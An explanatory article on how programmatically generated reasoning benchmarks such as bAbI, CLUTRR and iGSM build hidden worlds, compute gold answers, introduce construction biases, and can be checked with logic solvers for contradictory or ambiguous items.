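# Programmatically generated reasoning benchmarks: how to build them, check them and read their scores

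## What generated reasoning benchmarks are and why they are used

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. For most early tests of reasoning, people wrote the questions or collected them from exams and textbooks. In a programmatically generated benchmark, a computer program writes the questions. The program samples a small invented world, such as a family tree or a series of movements between rooms, computes the answer to a question about that world, and writes out the facts as a short story. The model being tested receives only the story and the question.

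Generated benchmarks spread largely because researchers worried that language models might be recalling correct answers from their training data. Models learn from enormous collections of text, and many published tests were already online when developers gathered that text. Outsiders can hardly check whether this has happened when a developer keeps its training data private. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worry led researchers towards tests that a program can make afresh.

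### One item and the parts that make it

Take an item about two people in a house. Its hidden world, the symbolic structure behind the story, starts with Mira and Tomas in the hallway and a lamp in the kitchen. Six events follow:

1. `go(Mira, kitchen)`
2. `get(Mira, lamp)`
3. `go(Tomas, garden)`
4. `go(Mira, office)`
5. `drop(Mira, lamp)`
6. `go(Mira, hallway)`

The program turns the events into this story:

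> Mira walked to the kitchen. She picked up the lamp. Tomas went out to the garden. Mira went to the office. She put down the lamp. Then she returned to the hallway.

The question is "Where is the lamp?" and the stored answer is "office". That answer depends on two facts, that Mira put the lamp down and that she was in the office at the time. The remaining sentences are distractors, facts the answer does not need. The last one can lead a model to give the wrong answer if it tracks Mira's location instead of the lamp's.

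Five working parts produce and mark such an item.

| Part | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | A random seed and difficulty settings | A complete item, built with the help of the solver and the renderer |
| Solver | The symbolic facts and the question | The answer, here "office" |
| Renderer | The symbolic facts | The sentences of the story |
| Gold answer | The solver's result, stored with the item | The standard against which the scorer marks |
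| Scorer | The model's answer and the gold answer, or the rules of the task | A mark, usually right or wrong |

The seed is a number that fixes the generator's random choices, so the same seed and settings give the same item. The gold answer is the only part that is data rather than a program.

Real collections follow this design closely. *REASONING CORE* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) gives each of its 50 generators the same interface. Each generator takes a seed and a difficulty setting and returns a prompt, a reference answer, a record of the item's properties and a scoring function. Comparing two strings of text is sometimes too crude a way to score an answer. In planning tasks, many different plans can reach the same goal, so the scorer executes the plan a model proposes and checks the result. Where the answer is a set, the scorer ignores the order of its members.

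### From bAbI to training environments

The best-known ancestor of these benchmarks is bAbI, a set of 20 tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). They were dissatisfied with existing reading tests because a single question might require several skills, and a wrong answer gave little indication of which one was missing. They modeled bAbI on software testing and intended each task to check one skill as simply as possible, such as chaining two facts, counting, or understanding "no longer".

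All 20 tasks came from one simulation, which worked like an old text adventure game. It contained people, places and objects, and tracked states such as where a thing was, what a person carried and whether someone was hungry. People could go somewhere, take an object, drop it or give it away. Constraints prevented them from picking up an object that someone else was holding or walking to an unconnected place. A story began as a list of commands such as "joe go playground", and because the simulation tracked the true state of the world, it could supply the answers. A simple grammar then varied the wording, replacing "get" with "picked up", "grabbed" or "took". The language was still very small, with about 150 words and typically four people, six places and three objects.

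Weston and colleagues tested whether a learning method could acquire these skills from examples. They trained small neural networks on 1,000 questions per task, tested them on another 1,000, and counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy, a threshold they called arbitrary. A standard recurrent network averaged 49%. Their best system averaged 93%, though its training data also marked which sentences mattered for each answer, and it still scored only 36% on finding a path between rooms. They cautioned that a system might solve every task and still be far from full reasoning, but thought a system that failed a task would probably fail on real problems of the same kind. They also asked that any method that succeeded on bAbI be shown to work on real data.

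Other generators used the same method with different subject matter. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), for example, replaced rooms and objects with family trees. The purpose of the benchmarks changed more when general language models arrived, because these models had already learned from vast amounts of ordinary text and could attempt an item after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. Researchers now tested whether a trained model already had a skill, whereas Weston and colleagues had tested whether a network could learn it. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) used generated logic problems, with worked examples in the prompt, to test two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

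Even bAbI has been reused in this role. In *BABILong*, Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) scattered the sentences of its stories through the text of long books and asked more than 30 models to find and combine them. With no book text added, median accuracy was 99% on questions that needed one fact, 64% on questions that needed two and 38% on questions that needed three. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) still describes the three-fact task as unsaturated among frontier models. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) uses a simulation much like bAbI's, with a state tracker that follows people and objects through rooms and also records where each person believes things are.

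Since 2025 developers have also used such generators and scorers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a model's answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A generator with a scorer suits this well because it can supply unlimited problems and mark the answers. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) released more than 100 generators for this purpose, and *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) covered 35 logic tasks, including Sudoku and ciphers. A later audit by Sileo and colleagues confirmed faults in some tasks of both. The company MiniMax used the SynLogic framework to make about 53,000 training samples for a released model, according to *MiniMax-M1* (2025).

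One generator can produce problems for both training and testing if its developers keep the two sets apart. *ArgGYM* (2026) has a frozen benchmark of 1,440 items, separate from the stream of new problems for training. Because both sets come from the same generator, however, the test may still include a type of problem that the model was trained on thousands of times.

### Four claimed advantages

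One advantage that supporters claim for generated benchmarks is that they provide new items on demand. Stojanovski and colleagues argue that this removes concerns about memorisation, because no two instances are identical. Kuratov and colleagues call generated benchmarks "immune" to contamination, the leakage of test items into training data, and Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, make the same claim for their own collection. Clarke and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that a model is very unlikely to have memorised a newly generated item, but they warn, in their study of CLADDER, a generator of questions about cause and effect, that new items can repeat patterns the model may have learned from earlier output of the same program.

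The answers are also known by construction, because the program that builds a world can compute what is true in it. Nobody has to label the items by hand, even when the stories are elaborate. In the murder mysteries generated for *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023), the murderer is the one suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity, so a short program can identify the murderer from the list of facts, however the story is worded. Lacombe and colleagues also check their answers with outside solvers, such as theorem provers, but they concede that a small fraction of items may contain errors, for example where the English wording does not quite match the formal problem.

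The third attraction is that builders can adjust the difficulty by changing a number, for example to enlarge a Sudoku grid, lengthen a proof or add people to a story. Some generators also separate different sources of difficulty. The one in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) sets the number of events that affect the object in question independently of the amount of clutter around it, which gives 60 combinations. Researchers can then see whether a model struggles with long chains of events or with distractors, which a single difficulty scale would mix together.

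Finally, the generator produces the path to the answer as well as the answer, which helps diagnose errors. In the fullest early use of this, Saparov and He translated each sentence of a model's written reasoning back into logic and compared it with the stored proof. In one item, the model must judge whether it is true that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. The intended proof goes from cat to carnivore to "not herbivorous", but the story also includes the fact that carnivores are mammals. A model that concluded "Fae is a mammal" had taken a valid step that did not lead to the answer. Across their experiments, the models were good at single steps but poor at choosing between several valid ones, a pattern that Saparov and He could not have found from the share of right answers alone.

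The sections that follow test each of these claims.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

Readers may confuse generated benchmarks with three other kinds of test. One is a fixed test written by people, such as GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems. People write problems with a variety of situations and phrasing that templates rarely match. But the collection does not grow, and any model developed after its release may have been trained on it.

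Another kind starts from human-written problems and changes the numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took problems from GSM8K, marked the names and quantities as variables, and added conditions to keep the arithmetic sensible, such as requiring a division to come out whole. A program then filled in new values to make 50 versions of each of 100 problems. The confusion arises because a program produces the final text here too. But the situation and the solution steps still come from the human author, so the program adds no new structure however many versions it writes.

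Changing only the surface of a problem is also difficult. The original study reported that accuracy fell on the new versions across 25 models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test with 20 of those models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. It also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, so harder arithmetic may explain some of the apparent trouble with reasoning.

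A language model can also write a test freely, with no hidden world or solver behind it. The model supplies the answers too, so a person has to check them. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) examined an Icelandic test whose questions a model had written and people had corrected, and still found errors that affect its validity. When Sprague and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write complete murder mysteries in one go, the stories were much alike and some risked contradicting themselves. In their benchmark, MuSR, a program therefore fixes the central facts and the answer first, and GPT-4 then elaborates the facts and writes the narrative around them. MuSR counts as a generated benchmark because the program sets the answer, even though a language model writes the prose.

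### Closed-world and open-world reading

The lamp is in the office only if nobody moved it after Mira put it down. The story never states this, but most readers assume it without noticing, because they expect the story to mention every event that matters. This is a closed-world reading, in which a fact that the text neither states nor implies counts as false. Under an open-world reading, such a fact counts as unknown, so the lamp could be anywhere.

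*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives a more practical example. A record lists a piece of software as having passed its tests but has no information on whether it is approved for deployment. If the question is whether the software is approved, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". The paper adds an intermediate rule, the local closed world, which treats a missing fact as false only if someone has declared that kind of fact complete. Under this rule, the answer is "no" if the list of approvals is declared complete and "unknown" if only the list of test results is.

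The gold answer thus depends on a convention as well as on the facts. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) makes this explicit with two versions of its generated rule stories. The closed-world version has the answers true and false, and the open-world version adds "unknown".

Models can fail to follow the convention even when the prompt states it. Belardinelli and colleagues posed each of 320 scenarios under all three rules and gave credit for a scenario only if a model answered all three versions correctly. On the scenarios where the rule can change the answer, six models scored between 18% and 99%. Mistral Medium answered almost 96% of all items correctly, but only 57% of those where the local rule made a missing fact count as "false". It often answered "unknown" instead. If the prompt had left out the rule, "unknown" would have been reasonable, but the scorer would still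 have marked it wrong.

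## Generating the hidden world and computing the answer

Before a generator writes a sentence, it needs facts, rules for what follows from them, and a question that the solver can answer. Builders have developed different kinds of hidden worlds for different subjects because the facts take different forms. Family ties stay fixed throughout a story, the ownership of an object can change with every event, and the quantities in an arithmetic problem depend on one another.

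### Families and other fixed relations

In CLUTRR, by Sinha and colleagues, each hidden world is a family. The generator uses 16 kinship rules, each of which combines two relations into one. For example, the child of a child is a grandchild, and the sibling of a parent is an uncle or aunt. The rules are gender-neutral, so the program chooses between "uncle" and "aunt" afterwards, based on the person's gender.

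Generation begins with a backbone family, which contains people and their closest ties, such as parent and child. Settings control how many children people can have and how likely they are to marry. *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning* (Sinha, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) describes the loop that an earlier prototype used. The program creates one person, adds a partner, and randomly chooses how many children they have and each child's gender. The children become the next parents, and the loop repeats until the family has the required number of generations.

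Next, the program applies the kinship rules repeatedly to fill in the relations missing from the backbone, a step logicians call closure. If Ruth is Paul's mother and Paul is Theo's father, closure adds the fact that Ruth is Theo's grandmother.

From the completed family, the program draws one fact as the target, which the model will have to infer. Suppose it draws "Theo is Iris's nephew". The program now looks for facts that imply the target, using a method called backward chaining. It picks a fact, picks a rule that could have produced that fact, and replaces the fact with the two that the rule combines. Sinha and colleagues use *k* for the number of facts in the finished chain. With *k* = 3, the chain could develop like this:

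| Stage | Rule used | Facts that imply the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target | None | Theo is Iris's nephew |
| After one replacement | A sibling's son is a nephew | Paul is Iris's brother. Theo is Paul's son. |
| After two replacements | A parent's son is a brother | Ruth is Iris's mother. Paul is Ruth's son. Theo is Paul's son. |

The story states the three facts in the last row and omits the target. To answer, a reader has to go from Iris to her mother Ruth, from Ruth to her son Paul, and from Paul to Theo.

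Sinha and colleagues run backward chaining for a fixed number of rounds, rather than stopping as soon as there is a proof, which lets them choose the length of the chain. Each rule replaces one fact with two, so getting from one fact to three takes only two replacements, as the table shows, although they describe *k* rounds as producing *k* facts. Anyone who rebuilds the procedure should count the facts at the end instead of relying on the number of rounds.

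The program can also take distractors from the completed family. It can add a branch that touches the chain at one end, such as a sister for Theo, or people with no connection to the chain. It can also add a detour that leaves the chain and rejoins it, such as Ruth being married to Carl and Paul being Carl's son. The detour gives the reader a second, longer route to the same answer, while the other additions don't lead to the answer.

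The same approach works for other relations, but each constrains the graph differently. *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) generates comparisons of age, size and weight, as well as networks of friends. Comparisons have a direction, so their graph must not contain a loop, which would imply, for example, that someone is older than themselves. A friendship graph can contain loops because friendship is mutual.

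### Events that change the world

A story about objects needs a world that changes over time. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* defines such a world as a group of five components:

`G = (P, O, E_dyn, E_stat, s_0)`

`P` is the set of people and `O` the set of objects. `E_dyn` is the list of events in chronological order, `E_stat` is a set of kinship facts that never change, and `s_0` is the world's initial state.

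The state of an object has three parts: its owner, its possessor and its integrity, which is either intact or broken. Owner and possessor are separate so that people can lend things. A transition function, written `δ`, takes the current state and the next event and returns the new state:

`s_t = δ(s_(t−1), e_t)`

Gifts, sales and exchanges change both the owner and the possessor. Loans and returns change only the possessor, and breakages and repairs change only the integrity. The function leaves nothing to chance, so the solver can simply apply it to one event after another. These are the first five events for an ivory chess piece in the paper's worked example, with the characters' names shortened:

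| Step | Event | Owner | Possessor | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting state | Karen | Karen | Intact |
| 1 | Karen sells the piece to Charity | Charity | Charity | Intact |
| 2 | Charity lends it to Dustin | Charity | Dustin | Intact |
| 3 | Dustin returns it to Charity | Charity | Charity | Intact |
| 4 | Charity breaks it | Charity | Charity | Broken |
| 5 | Charity exchanges it with Esther for an ebony cane | Esther | Esther | Broken |

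Every cell in the last three columns can serve as a gold answer. For example, after step 2 Charity owns the piece but Dustin possesses it. The generator writes questions about any of the three parts of the state, either at the end of the story or after a given number of events. The exchange in step 5 also changes the state of the cane, which now belongs to Charity, so a single event can link the histories of different objects.

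The generator rejects events whose preconditions fail. Under the paper's rules, people can sell, exchange or give away an object only if they both own and possess it. Charity could not sell the piece between steps 2 and 3, because Dustin has it. The generator would also reject a repair before step 4, because the piece is still intact. The builder has some choice over these preconditions, since real people sometimes sell things they have lent out, but every event the generator accepts must have a defined result.

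The generator can use the same record of states to create a harder kind of question. It removes one event from the story, and the model has to work out what that event was. This works only if exactly one event fits the gap.

### Dependency graphs for arithmetic stories

In an arithmetic story, the solver has to calculate some quantities from others. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) represents these calculations as a dependency graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. Each calculated node also has an operation, which is addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The graph has no loops, so the solver can start from the given numbers and fill in the remaining nodes in order until it reaches the one in the question.

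A very small example has three quantities:

> There are 4 lions in the city zoo. The zoo has 5 more elephants than lions. How many animals does the zoo have?

Arrows run from lions to elephants, and from both to the total. The solver starts with 4 lions, then calculates 9 elephants, and then a total of 13.

The reader has to infer that the total is the sum of lions and elephants. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call arrows that the reader must infer implicit, and those stated in the story explicit. The implicit arrows here also depend on the zoo having no other animals. Zhou, Liu and colleagues wrote the generator that Zhang, Neubig and Yue built on. In *GSM-∞* (2025), they put this closed-world assumption in the prompt, telling the model that animals not mentioned in the problem do not exist.

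Researchers usually measure difficulty by the number of operations, but they count operations differently. Zhang, Neubig and Yue count arrows, so the zoo problem has three operations although it takes only two additions. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, count the steps of a written solution, including one for looking up each given number. The differences grow with the size of the problem. If a zoo has five kinds of animal and the story gives the number of each, finding the total involves five arrows and four additions, but the written solution has nine steps. A "ten-operation" problem in one paper may be much easier than one in another.

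The size of the graph controls the number of operations only roughly, because the question may need just a small part of it. Zhou and colleagues pick a node to ask about and list the quantities needed to calculate it, each after the ones it depends on. They then keep only the graphs whose questions take the required number of operations. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that iGSM, Ye and colleagues' generator, can filter its problems in the same way.

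In iGSM, each quantity stated in the story can depend on up to four randomly chosen inputs, one of which may be a random number. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, and 17 + 13 gives 7. This keeps the numbers small, which makes wrong answers less likely to come from slips in long multiplication. Ye and colleagues also used the stored structure to separate training problems from test problems. They reduced each solution to a template without its names and numbers, and assigned each template to only one of the two sets. This separates the sets more strongly than changing the numbers would. They estimate that problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion templates.

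Adding a distractor to a dependency graph can change the answer. For example, adding 3 monkeys to the city zoo would raise the total from 13 to 16. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by allowing arrows to run from the original graph to the added quantities but never back. They could add that a second zoo has twice as many monkeys as the city zoo has elephants. This sentence is hard to dismiss as irrelevant because it mentions a quantity the solver needs, but it doesn't change the total.

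The generator can also create reverse problems. It calculates everything as before, but hides one of the starting numbers and asks for it. For example, the solver might be told that the zoo has 13 lions and elephants in all and 5 more elephants than lions, and would find the number of lions from *x* + (*x* + 5) = 13. Reverse problems that involve multiplication can lead to quadratic equations with more than one solution. Zhou and colleagues reduced the chance of this but did not rule it out.

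### Rule theories

A fourth kind of hidden world is a rule theory, a list of facts and if-then rules. RuleTaker (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), its successor ProofWriter, and PrOntoQA, the generator Saparov and He used in their experiments, all use rule theories. Suppose the facts are that Alice is brave and calm, and the rules are that anyone brave is proud, anyone brave and calm is wise, and anyone tired and brave is rude. The solver applies every rule whose conditions hold and repeats this until it finds nothing new, a method called forward chaining. It proves that Alice is proud and wise, but not that she is rude, because no fact or rule makes her tired. The rules it used form a proof, and *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) uses the proofs supplied with ProofWriter's items to study how models reason internally.

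### Building forwards and building backwards

A generator can build any of these worlds forwards, by sampling facts and having the solver find what follows from them, or backwards, by choosing the answer and then adding facts that prove it. CLUTRR has used both methods. Its 2018 prototype sampled a path through the family and then worked out how the people at the two ends were related, whereas the later version samples the target relationship first and then builds a chain of relationships that implies it.

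The main strength of forward construction is that the answer cannot conflict with the facts, because the solver calculates it from them. But the question may not need all the facts that the generator counts. In the full example, the chess piece goes through ten events, so *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* gives the item a depth of ten. The question is who has the piece at the end. The last event is a sale to Eric, so a model can get the right answer from that sentence alone. To guard against this, the paper marks an answer correct only if the model also writes out the right sequence of states. A builder who copied the generator but scored only the final answer would overstate how much reasoning the items require.

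With backward construction, the builder chooses the answer and knows that a proof of the intended length exists. In a CLUTRR chain without distractors, every fact is also necessary. If the story leaves out Paul's relation to Ruth, nothing connects Iris to Theo. But any fact or rule that the generator adds after building the proof may allow a shorter proof of the answer or prove something that the generator has marked as false.

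Two checks address the weaknesses of both methods. The builder can run the solver on the finished set of facts and compare its result with the planted answer. The builder can also remove one fact at a time and rerun the solver to find which facts the answer needs.

Neither direction produces an even spread of answers by itself. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared the two using small rule theories like the one about Alice. Each item was a true-or-false question about whether a given property could be proved. One method, Rule-Priority, worked forwards. It sampled the numbers of properties, facts and rules, filled them in at random, and found the answer by forward chaining. The other, Label-Priority, first marked each property as true or false and then sampled facts and rules that agreed with the marks, leaving out any random rule that would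 prove a property marked false.

Under Rule-Priority, the number of rules was a good predictor of the answer. The answer was "true" in about 50% of items with 38 rules, but in 93% of items with 80. This is because an extra rule can prove something new but can never undo an existing proof, so a larger theory tends to prove more. The number of rules also helped predict the answer under Label-Priority, though the pattern was different.

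Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the number of rules still predicted the answer when items were sampled uniformly from all possible items. Over 99.99% of such a sample would also have the maximum of 30 properties and 120 rules, because there are far more ways to fill a large theory than a small one.

These differences had a large effect on what a model learned. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on items from one method and tested it on both. After training on Rule-Priority items, it answered 96% of the deepest Rule-Priority items correctly but only 57% of the deepest Label-Priority items. After training on Label-Priority items, it answered 99% of the deepest Label-Priority items correctly, but its accuracy on Rule-Priority items was as low as 53% at one depth. Both methods can produce every possible item and use the same rules of logic, so a model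 that had learned to reason should have done well on both. The experiment is old and its model was trained only for this task, but it shows that the construction method leaves a pattern strong enough for a model to learn instead of the reasoning.

Arithmetic can also make some answers more common than others. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a version of iGSM that used arithmetic modulo 5, where the only possible answers are 0 to 4. Guessing 0 every time would score about 32%, compared with 20% if all five answers were equally likely. Multiplication probably explains much of this, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0. If two factors are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 4, their product is 0 in 9 of 25 cases.

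Backward construction gives builders more control over the answers, but it doesn't balance them automatically. Sinha and colleagues draw the target uniformly, and the effect depends on what the program draws from. For example, if a couple has three married children, each of whom has three children, the family contains 18 pairs of grandparent and grandchild but only 6 of parent and child-in-law. If the program draws uniformly from all the facts in the family, "grandchild" will be the answer three times as often as "child-in-law". To make the answers equally common, the program has to draw the type of relation first and then a pair of people who have it.

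The planted proof can also let a model answer without using every fact. Only one of CLUTRR's 16 rules ends with a marriage, the rule that a child's spouse is a son-in-law or daughter-in-law. In a story with two facts and no distractors, a model asked how Anna is related to Ruth can therefore answer "daughter-in-law" just from reading that Anna is somebody's wife, without using the fact that connects her husband to Ruth. Longer chains weaken this pattern because more rules can combine.

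An uneven spread of answers can be deliberate. In the kinship part of *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, grandparents and great-grandparents make up half the answers in the initial training data, while the test covers the groups of relations evenly. A model that had only learned to favor the common answers would gain little from that on the test.

### What "correct by construction" covers

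The solver computes each answer by applying the program's rules to the program's facts, so the answer is correct by construction only for the hidden world. The story the model reads may support a different answer or none.

The last event in the chess piece's history is an example. The program records a sale that makes Eric the owner, but in the story Karen "decides to" sell him the piece. The renderer has several wordings for each kind of transfer, and this is one of them. A careful reader could object that a person who has decided to sell something may still have it, so the story leaves some doubt about "Eric", the correct answer in the hidden world.

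Even inside the hidden world, "correct" means only that the answer agrees with the rules in the code. The same worked example makes a character called Bella the son of one person and the mother of another. The program evidently has no rule that a son cannot be a mother, so it can still follow the chain of relations through Bella to a great-aunt. Readers, who assume that a son cannot be a mother, may conclude that the story contains a mistake or that two characters share a name.

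A faulty rule can do more damage than a missing one. Under one of the rules printed for CLUTRR, the grandparent of a person's child is that person's parent. This is false for a woman's father-in-law, who is also her child's grandfather. A program that applied the rule without a further check while completing the family would record him as her father, and the solver would then return the false relation as a gold answer.

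The solver may use facts that the story leaves out. For example, Ruth may be Iris's mother in the complete family, while the story identifies her only as the grandmother of Iris's son. A reader then can't tell whether Ruth is Iris's mother or mother-in-law. Running the solver on the complete family would not reveal this ambiguity, because that family includes the missing fact, so the check has to start from the facts stated in the story.

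## Checking that a question has exactly one answer

Starting from the facts in the story, the builder has to work out which other worlds they could describe.

### The determinacy test

The test covers every world that fits what the reader knows. Let `S` be the facts stated in the story and `B` the background rules, such as "nobody is their own parent". Let `W` be the set of worlds in which every fact in `S` and every rule in `B` is true, and let `a(w)` be the answer to the question in world `w`.

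- If `W` is empty, the story is contradictory.
- If `a(w)` takes two or more values, the question is underdetermined.
- If `a(w)` has the same value in every world, the answer is determined.

The worlds can differ in ways that do not affect the answer. The story about the lamp leaves open what Tomas did in the garden, but the lamp is in the office whatever he did.

If there are few possible worlds, a program can list them all and compute the answer in each. For larger problems, builders use a logic solver, which takes a set of statements and either finds a world that makes them all true or proves that no such world exists. Statements that can all be true together are satisfiable. With `g` for the gold answer, `∧` for "and" and `¬` for "not", the test takes two calls to the solver:

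1. Is `S ∧ B` satisfiable? If not, the story is contradictory.
2. Is `S ∧ B ∧ ¬g` satisfiable? If not, the gold answer is true in every world. If it is, the solver returns a world in which the gold answer is false.

The first call is easy to forget, but without it a contradictory story passes the test, because no world fits the story at all, including one where the gold answer is false. Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Less but Sufficient*. They took sets of facts from CLUTRR items and added one false fact to each, for example that someone's sister was also their child. A check only for whether an answer followed from the facts passed 99.9% of these contradictory sets. A separate check for conflicts, using the same kinship rules, caught at least 99.8% of them and wrongly flagged at most 0.8% of sound sets.

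If the second call returns a world, the question may have two possible answers, or the gold answer may be wrong. A third call, on `S ∧ B ∧ g`, helps to separate these cases. If it returns no world, the gold answer is false in every world that satisfies `S ∧ B`.

### A worked example

Consider this item:

> Ana is Ben's mother. Carl is Ben's grandfather. How is Carl related to Ana?

CLUTRR's rules give the answer "father". The rule responsible is the faulty one from the previous section, which Sinha and colleagues print in their appendix with the conclusion first and the two conditions after it:

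`[inv-child, X, Y] ⊢ [[child, X, Z], [inv-grand, Z, Y]]`

In these rules, `[child, X, Z]` means that `Z` is the child of `X`. This is easy to misread because the appendix describes names without the prefix `inv-` as running from child to parent. But in the appendix's own example, `[inv-grand, X, Y]` means "grandfather" and takes its gender from `Y`, so `Y` is the grandfather. The rule for in-laws uses the same order. It combines `[child, X, Z]` with `[SO, Z, Y]`, where `SO` stands for "significant other", and concludes that `Y` is the son-in-law or daughter-in-law of `X`, which is only right if `Z` is the child of `X`. The faulty rule therefore means that if Ben is Ana's child and Carl is Ben's grandparent, Carl is Ana's parent.

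To run the test, the builder also needs some general rules about families. Suppose that everyone has exactly two parents, a mother and a father, that the two are married to each other, and that a grandfather is the father of a parent. Ben then has a father whom the story does not mention. If we call him Dan, two kinds of world fit the story:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's parents | Ana and Dan | Ana and Dan |
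| Ana's father | Carl | Another man |
| Dan's father | Another man | Carl |
| Carl's relation to Ana | Father | Father-in-law |

When the builder adds "Carl is not Ana's father" to the story and the rules, the solver returns World 2, so the question is underdetermined. If Ben's parents need not be married, Carl could also be the father of a man Ana never married, a relation for which English has no common word.

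The solver can find World 2 only if it can add people the story doesn't mention. If only Ana, Ben and Carl could exist, Ana would be the only possible link between Carl and Ben, and the test would accept "father". It may be reasonable to assume that a story about a zoo mentions every animal there, but any reader knows that Ben has a father, who may be someone the story doesn't mention.

One way to repair the item is to add a sentence:

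> Ben's father is Dan, and Dan's father is Erik.

World 2 is now impossible because Dan would have two fathers. The solver finds no world in which Carl is not Ana's father, so the answer is determined. The repair relies on four assumptions:

- Ben has only two parents, and a stepparent does not count as one.
- Nobody has more than one father.
- A grandfather is a parent's father, which excludes step-grandfathers and great-grandfathers.
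- Carl and Erik are different people.

It no longer matters whether Ana and Dan are married. But the repair has changed the reasoning, because the reader now has to rule out Dan's side of the family before answering. The builder could instead write "Carl is Ben's grandfather on his mother's side", which also fixes the ambiguity but makes the item easier because it almost states the answer.

### Faults and ambiguities in CLUTRR

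The same difficulty affects a large part of CLUTRR. Jwa and colleagues examined 4,361 of its test questions and found that about 47% depend on one of four combinations of relations that leave room for a step-relative or an in-law:

| Relative | CLUTRR's conclusion | Other possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent of one's child | Parent | Parent-in-law |
| Uncle or aunt of one's child | Sibling | Sibling-in-law |
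| Child of one's spouse | Child | Stepchild |
| Grandchild of one's spouse | Grandchild | Step-grandchild |

Jwa and colleagues write these combinations in the reverse order, for example "child of a grandparent", but only the order in the table matches CLUTRR's rules.

Removing these questions leaves 2,307 that Jwa and colleagues call unambiguous. Some of these still depend on the assumption that two children of the same parent are full siblings. A stricter set that excludes this step has 330 questions, about 8% of the total. Jwa and colleagues say the answers to these questions would be the same in any real family.

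Earlier researchers had found far fewer faults, partly because they were looking for something else. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, had GPT-3 turn each story into symbolic facts and then gave the facts to a logic solver. On the original CLUTRR data the method did much worse than they expected, and they traced this mostly to errors in the data. They then generated 400 new items with a corrected version of the code, CLUTRR 1.3. The method gave the stored answer on 363 of them. Of the other 37, they blamed GPT-3's reading of the story for 21 and the data for 16:

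| Items | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The sentence for a distractor names the wrong person | A woman becomes the mother of her own son's great-uncle |
| 5 | The family graph is wrong | A girl's aunt is also her father's wife |
| 1 | The gold answer is wrong | "Mother" instead of "mother-in-law" |
| 1 | The wording is ambiguous | Two "grandsons" of one person are meant to be brothers but could be cousins |

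Most of these faults would show up in the first call to the solver, because they make the story contradict itself. The fault involving the aunt might not, because a man could marry his late wife's sister. That story is contradictory only if the background rules make a man's wife the mother of his children.

The 16 faults amount to 4% of the items, but this is not an estimate of how many questions are underdetermined, because Yang and colleagues looked for faults only where their method disagreed with the stored answer. They clearly knew about cases like Ana's, because their solver has a rule that makes the grandparent of a person's child either a parent or a parent-in-law. Anyone who runs the determinacy test on finished text could run into errors like GPT-3's 21 mistakes. In one, GPT-3 turned the sentence "Watt and Celestine asked their mother" into the fact that one of the two was the other's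 mother. A person should therefore check the items that the test flags before they are removed.

Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues checked CLUTRR stories by hand, and *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) lists three that have two answers. In one, Chester is Hampton's father, Serena is Hampton's sister, and Orville is Serena's grandfather. Orville could be Chester's father or his father-in-law, just as Carl could be Ana's.

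Another of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to list the alternatives correctly. Ellsworth has a brother, Nick, and a son, Tony, whose grandmother is Daisie. The question is how Nick is related to Daisie, and the paper gives "mother" and "mother-in-law" as the possible answers. "Mother" is right if Daisie is Ellsworth's mother. But if she is Ellsworth's wife's mother, she is Ellsworth's mother-in-law, not Nick's. A program that listed the possible worlds and computed the answer in each would have avoided this mistake.

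Sinha and colleagues call their rules "logically sound" and write that they chose them to avoid ambiguity. The rules don't always hold in real families, where a child's grandparent may be the speaker's parent-in-law, but the tests with people are a better defence. On stories with two to six facts, trained annotators with unlimited time answered every question correctly, taking about six minutes each. Crowd workers with a time limit did worse, scoring 85% on two facts and 41% on six. If readers had no shared way of choosing between "father" and "father-in-law", the annotators should have disagreed with the gold answers on some items. Their perfect score suggests that they treated a child's grandparent as the speaker's own parent unless the story gave them a reason not to, though they may have learned this convention in training.

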